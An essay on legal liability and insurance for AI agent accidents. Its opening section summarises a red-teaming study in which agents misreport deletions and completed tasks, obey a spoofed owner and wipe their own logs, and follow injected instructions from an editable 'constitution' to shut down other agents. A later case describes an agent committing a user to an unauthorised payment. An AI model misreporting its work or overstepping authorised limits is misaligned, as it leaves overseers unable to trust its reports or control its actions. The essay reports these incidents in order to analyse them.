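Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents of Chaos* how records and controls can fail. They ran six OpenClaw agents on virtual machines rented from Fly.io. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and persistent memory, and they could run commands without restriction. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted.

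In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could no longer reach the mail through the agent, but found the email still in the mailbox at Proton, the email provider. Anyone relying on Ash's report would have misjudged both the deletion and the damage, while Proton's record was correct.

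In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed the trick in the original channel because the account's permanent ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name and then deleted its own memory, settings and records of past interactions. An operator who keeps the only logs where the agent can edit them may therefore lose the evidence along with the data. A copy that the agent cannot reach would prevent this.

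A third researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a "constitution", a set of rules in an online file that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added instructions, and Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from a chat server. Ash's memory contained the link, but the instructions were in somebody else's file, so an investigator would need to know what that file contained when Ash read it.

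The agents did not reliably stop themselves either. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied to the next person who wrote to it. When asked to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. In a different test, Moonshot's service repeatedly cut off an agent's replies about politically sensitive subjects, giving only "unknown error" as the reason. The agent ran on Kimi, whose weights are public, but it used Moonshot's hosted copy, so Moonshot could interrupt it without telling the operator why.

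Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility for such agents is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". For the email reset, they consider the researcher who asked for it, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness and the model provider, but do not choose between them. Their conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because they had the full conversation, which shows who requested the reset, who approved it and what access the agent had. A court could weigh those facts as it does in other cases where several people were careless. Most victims will have far less evidence, and tracing responsibility is even harder when one agent's message prompts another agent to act.

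The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it gives no failure rate. The researchers were deliberately adversarial, the agents had unusually broad access, and OpenClaw was at an early stage of development.

### Reconstructing fault from the agent's design

If a claimant obtains the records, a court could use them to apply Operational Agency, Mukherjee and Chang's method of treating an agent's features as evidence about the people behind it. Besides the agent's safeguards, the court would look at what the agent was built to pursue, as evidence of those people's intent, and at the risks the agent could predict, as evidence of what they should have foreseen.

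The method then uses a graph in which arrows connect people, companies and agents. Each arrow represents an influence, such as a design choice or a prompt, and is weighted heavy, moderate or light. In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow is heavy if the developer's tests had revealed the problem and the developer kept weak safeguards. The user's arrow is light for an ordinary request, but heavy if the user told the agent to bypass access restrictions.

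In the customer list case, one arrow would run from the provider to the agent and another from the operator to the agent. The provider's arrow would have more weight if its tests had shown unwanted deletions and it still hadn't required confirmation. The weight of the operator's arrow would reflect the vague request and the unnecessary login to the supplier's system. This method is useful for organizing a dispute because each side has to identify the choice it is criticizing. But the weights are judgments, and two experts could reasonably assign different weights to the same arrow.

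The method is weakest on foreseeability. Mukherjee and Chang would count knowledge in the training data as evidence of what a developer should have known, though they accept that courts have not yet worked out the limits. A model trained on much of the internet has training data about almost every kind of accident, so without strict limits nearly any accident would count as foreseeable. They would also treat a system's logged warnings as evidence against a developer that ignored them. This is fair in a single case, but it gives developers a reason to log fewer warnings. They want legislatures to require good records for high-risk systems, which would leave out most everyday agents.

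The proposal does not cover factual causation or damages, so the supplier would still have difficulty recovering a purely financial loss. A developer would also not be at fault under the proposal if its safeguards were sound and a reasonable developer could not have predicted the harm.

Local agents have one advantage, which is that they are easier to test after an incident. OpenClaw's code is public, and a fully local operator has a copy of the model, so an expert can give the same version the same request a hundred times and count how often it deletes the list. The count would be good evidence of a tendency, though it would not prove what happened on the day. A hosted model may have changed or disappeared before the case reaches court, and the claimant would need the provider's help to test the old version.

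## How is the loss divided, and how should it be?

Suppose the economic-loss rule does not block the claim, and the records are good enough for a court to find that three parties were careless and that each contributed to the supplier's $40,000 loss. The court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the agent provider, whose harness sent the instruction without asking for confirmation. It assigns 30 percent to the operator, who left the agent signed in to the ordering system, and 20 percent to the model provider. These percentages are invented to show how much the rules for dividing a loss matter.

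### Dividing $40,000

The agent provider's share is $20,000, the operator's is $12,000 and the model provider's is $8,000. If all three can pay, the supplier recovers everything.

If the operator is insolvent, perhaps because it lost its customer list, the supplier recovers only $28,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it can still collect the full $40,000 from either the agent provider or the model provider, which then have to divide the operator's unpaid $12,000 between them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that US courts and statutes usually divide such a shortfall in proportion to fault. The agent provider would then pay about $28,571 in total and the model provider about $11,429.

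In some states, a defendant owes the whole loss only if it bears at least 51 percent of the fault, and the agent provider falls just short of that threshold. Moving one percentage point of fault from the operator to the agent provider would raise the supplier's recovery from $28,000 to $40,000, although nobody can measure fault that precisely. California has no such threshold and keeps joint and several liability for economic losses.

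The supplier's own carelessness can also reduce what it recovers. If the court found it 10 percent at fault for not checking an unusual order, most states would deduct $4,000. In Maryland and a few other states it would recover nothing, because they still bar a claimant who was even slightly careless.

An indemnity changes who finally pays, but not how much the supplier receives. If the operator is solvent and has promised to cover the agent provider's losses, the provider can pay the supplier $20,000 and reclaim it from the operator, raising the operator's cost from $12,000 to $32,000. If the agent provider has made a similar promise to the model provider, the model provider can reclaim the other $8,000 from the agent provider, which can then reclaim it from the operator.

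With a fully local agent, there may be no commercial supplier to share the loss. The court might find that neither the harness's volunteer developers nor the model's publisher was careless, in which case the operator owes the whole $40,000. Or it might keep the same percentages, but the supplier might be unable to collect from a foundation with no money or a publisher abroad. The table assumes the second outcome for the local agent:

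| Situation | Supplier recovers under several liability | Under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Operator insolvent | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| Fully local agent; only the operator can pay | $12,000 | $40,000 |
| Fully local agent; operator insolvent too | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability helps the supplier only if at least one party at fault has money. In the third row it also makes a small business pay for other people's mistakes, which is harder to defend than making a large AI company do so.

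### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In a US trial, a jury often sets each party's percentage share. People sometimes blame the AI itself, but a jury cannot assign it a share because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes in a study of 199 US adults recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, which produced 398 sets of answers.

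The accidents were a faked kidnapping using a cloned voice, a diet that put someone in hospital, a leaked novel and a loss of data. The data loss is similar to the customer-list example. A restaurant owner gave an agent the password to a server he shared with an electronics shop and asked it to fix his slow website. The agent deleted the shop's records to free up space, which cost the shop $100,000. The shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

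Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that built and supplied the AI (the "deployer" in the study) and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any. Of the participants who passed an attention check, 36 percent had blamed the AI in at least one accident.

That left 97 sets of answers in which the AI's share had to be reassigned. In 71 of them (73 percent), the company did not take on all of it. The user's share rose in 31, the victim's in 23, and both in 17. But this count includes people who only scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The user's or the victim's share rose by more than a proportional amount in 26 of 95 cases (27 percent).

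Three participants began by assigning 10 percent of the loss to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. The first then moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and cut the company's to 30 percent. On a $100,000 loss, the victim could recover at most $90,000 under the first division, about $88,000 under the second and $75,000 under the third.

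The 27 percent figure is the better evidence that people shift blame towards users and victims, because the 73 percent figure depends on the assumption that the company should take over all the AI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues discuss that position but do not fully endorse it.

The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users who supply or use generative AI carelessly. Jurors might then invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers explained different liability rules to participants and showed them the financial result of each answer. Among participants who saw a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed it. One participant, whose rule gave a victim nothing at 50 percent fault, cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before. The proposal would help a victim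 when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when blame shifts to the victim.

The study cannot predict real verdicts. Every participant had a university degree, and they judged one-paragraph stories without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. No comparison group repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their answers because they reconsidered, not because the AI was removed. The scenarios also treated the AI's developer and supplier as one company, so the results don't show how jurors would split fault between an agent provider and a model provider.

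### Who should pay?

One common answer is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Lawfare argues that this is generally the producer, which chooses the agent's training, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. For example, a provider can write a confirmation step once and protect every customer. Spreading the cost may also add little to each customer's bill. If one customer in 10,000 caused a $40,000 loss each year, covering those losses would cost $4 per customer a year.

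But the operator could have prevented the same loss in seconds by signing the agent out of the ordering system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, which holds that a party that can reduce a risk will do too little about it if it never has to pay for the harm. It also notes that current rules can expose the person who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the faulty memory that led to it. The prevention argument therefore supports giving both the provider and the operator a share of the loss, even if the provider's is larger.

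Another answer is that whoever controls the agent should bear the loss. The Berlin think tank interface compares agents to automated vehicles, for which British law shields users who have no effective control and moves responsibility towards manufacturers and software developers. The comparison fits a hosted agent fairly well but a split agent less well, because a passenger cannot give the car more powers or switch off its brakes, while an operator can do roughly that to an agent. The British system also relies on compulsory motor insurance, under which the insurer normally pays the injured person first and then pursues whoever was at fault. Nothing similar exists for agents.

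In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) refines the control argument by asking whether the agent stayed within the task the user had authorized. In one reported case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In Yao's view, Heyneman had authorized the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a major payment.

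Under this approach, the agent's developer should bear a larger share of the $40,000 loss than of the $60,000 loss in the customer-list example. The agent caused the $60,000 loss by deleting records, which was a terrible way to tidy a list but still an attempt at the task. It caused the $40,000 loss by sending the supplier an instruction, which was not part of the task. This distinction is sensible and does not depend on where the agent ran. It is less useful when an operator has rewritten a free harness, because the operator is then partly the developer.

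It can also seem fair that whoever profits from an agent should pay for its accidents. This argument explains why a donation-funded foundation should owe less than a company selling subscriptions. But it applies to operators as well as providers. An operator who pays $240 a year for an agent may save much more than that in wages, and so profit more from it than the provider does.

The last argument is that liability should rest with whoever can pay. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and distribute the cost among the public. Many AI companies could do the same. But an agent provider may also be a startup with three employees, and the ability to pay does not show who was careless.

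Who bears the final cost should depend more on who controlled the agent and who could have prevented the damage than on who can pay. But ability to pay is a good reason to let the victim collect from a solvent party first. Joint and several liability allows for both, because the company that pays the victim can then seek the others' shares.

A more radical option is to name one responsible party in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, centred on a "single responsible operator" (in EU law, "operator" can also mean a provider). Victims would know whom to sue. This would not help the supplier, because an agent that tidies a customer list is not high-risk. Singapore's government is still comparing the options, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) works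 through a hypothetical case under both negligence and strict liability.

### Objections to provider liability

Open-source developers have the best objection to paying for the damage. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they cannot monitor how people use their models, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Other people can also remove a model's safety features and pass the altered copy on. Making the original developer pay for all the damage that follows would punish it for harm it could not stop, and might lead it to stop releasing models.

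This objection does not apply to everyone who handles an open model. Axios asks who should pay when a company's agent damages another business while using an open model hosted by a cloud provider. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors, including cloud providers and companies that retrain models for customers, liable for foreseeable harm from missing or defective safeguards. Drawing the line at commercial distributors is reasonable because they have customers, revenue and a chance to test the model.

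The same work describes a proposal from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, to give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection from liability. An agent's harness would be difficult to classify under that scheme, because the same copy of OpenClaw can book a gym class or empty a database.

Providers also object to paying for misuse. In Krook's example, a developer argues that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the jailbreak happened, and possibly that its safeguards were good enough. The publisher of a downloaded model has no session records, so it would find this defence hardest to use, even though it had the least chance to intervene. A fair rule would require the claimant to show that the published version was at fault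 when used as intended.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. If providers covered every loss, operators would have less reason to restrict logins or read confirmation requests. This is a good argument against making the provider pay for everything, but not against giving it a substantial share of the loss. In the worked division, the operator still owes $12,000, enough to make a small business careful. Moral hazard affects providers too, since liability caps and customer indemnities can leave them with little to lose from a badly designed agent.

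### Should local agents carry lighter liability?

A rule based only on where an agent's commands run would be easy to exploit, even though it seems natural to ask less of a provider when its agent runs on someone else's computer. The user can inspect that machine, limit what the agent may open and shut it down.

Suppose the law halved an agent provider's share of any loss caused by commands run on a user's device. In the worked example, moving the last step from the provider's cloud to the operator's laptop would cut the provider's share from $20,000 to $10,000. The provider could keep its model, its subscription income and its power to update the harness, so it would shift the risk without giving up much control. The agent might also gain access to every file on the laptop. *Amazon v. Perplexity* already gives providers one legal reason to route agents through users' devices, and the reduced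 share would give them another.

There is no evidence so far that a provider has moved an agent for this reason. Speed, convenience and the cost of running servers probably matter more. Still, a discount would be worth most to the providers whose agents cause the most damage, and they least deserve one.

A better rule would reduce a provider's liability only as far as the provider gives up control. A company that sells a split agent still chooses the model, the default settings and the updates, so it should be liable for those wherever the commands run. A company that publishes weights has a much stronger case for reduced liability, because it cannot withdraw a copy.

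The opposite mistake would be to make hosted providers heavily liable while imposing almost no liability for free local software. Some customers might then choose the local version because it was cheaper or less restricted, and their victims would have only the operator to pursue.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could pay the supplier even if the operator could not. Many existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI, and that technology errors-and-omissions policies (for mistakes in technology services) may cover some privacy and data claims. The operator might therefore recover part of its own $60,000, depending on whether its policy covers accidents or only attacks.

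The supplier's $40,000 loss is harder to insure. The standard US business policy, commercial general liability, covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. It usually wouldn't cover a purely financial loss like the supplier's, even without an AI exclusion.

Insurers are now narrowing these policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), together they can remove all three kinds of cover from a general liability policy, and injury and property damage from cover for a company's products. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which applies to machine-learning systems that can create "content or responses",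 including code. An agent that writes and runs commands would almost certainly meet it.

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for the use or development of AI. The exclusion is designed for policies including errors-and-omissions policies, which are more likely than general liability policies to cover a financial loss.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that US regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. Approval lets an insurer use a form but does not show that it has. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the company's exclusions told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. No court had yet interpreted them in a leading case, so an operator should read its own policy at renewal.

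A small market for dedicated AI cover is growing at the same time. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, catalogued 26 products, existing policy types and exclusions. Their examples suggest who can buy what:

| Seller | Main buyers or focus | Details as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies whose agents undergo an AIUC-1 audit | Cover of up to $50 million |
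| Testudo | Mid-sized companies | Began underwriting in January 2026 |
| Vouch | Technology startups | Launched in 2024 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |
| Apollo ibott | Autonomous systems, including agents | Sold through the Lloyd's market |

The customer-list business would probably try HSB first for insurance. The catalogue lists nothing designed for households, so someone like Andrew, the gym-goer, would have to hope that an ordinary home policy applied. Leung and colleagues also warn that they recorded insurers' public statements, and that the actual contract might not cover a particular accident.

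Trout and colleagues describe the current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. The lead author works for AIUC, which gives them a commercial interest, but here they are criticizing their own market. For losses of $60,000 and $40,000, a $50 million limit is irrelevant. A small operator needs to be able to get a policy at a sensible price that covers mistakes made by the model.

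That last point is in doubt because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together have more than 80 percent of the market for supplying models to businesses through an API, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure in an upstream model, at least for now. With that exclusion, the operator might be covered if a badly configured harness deleted the list, but not if the model deleted it after misinterpreting "tidy".

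The insurer would need evidence to tell these apart. Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same prompt to the model without the harness and checking the system's instructions and logs. They consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without such records. An operator that runs its agent fully locally can do this test itself if it kept its logs. An operator of a hosted agent may need help from its provider, which the insurer could pursue next.

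Insurance does not have to make operators careless. An insurer can charge less for an agent that asks before deleting anything, or refuse to cover one with unrestricted access. Insurers have done something similar before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. It tested products against safety standards, and in practice its mark came to determine whether a product could be insured. Agents change much faster than sprinklers or wiring, so inspecting them once a year would not be enough.

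Providers could also include protection in the subscription. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that contracts for generative AI already include some supplier indemnities, and a provider could offer a limited one for accidental deletions or mistaken orders. The provider would know more about the agent's failure rate than an outside insurer and could spread the cost over all its customers. The operator of a fully local agent built from free software has no subscription that could include this protection, so it would have to buy its own insurance or set money aside.
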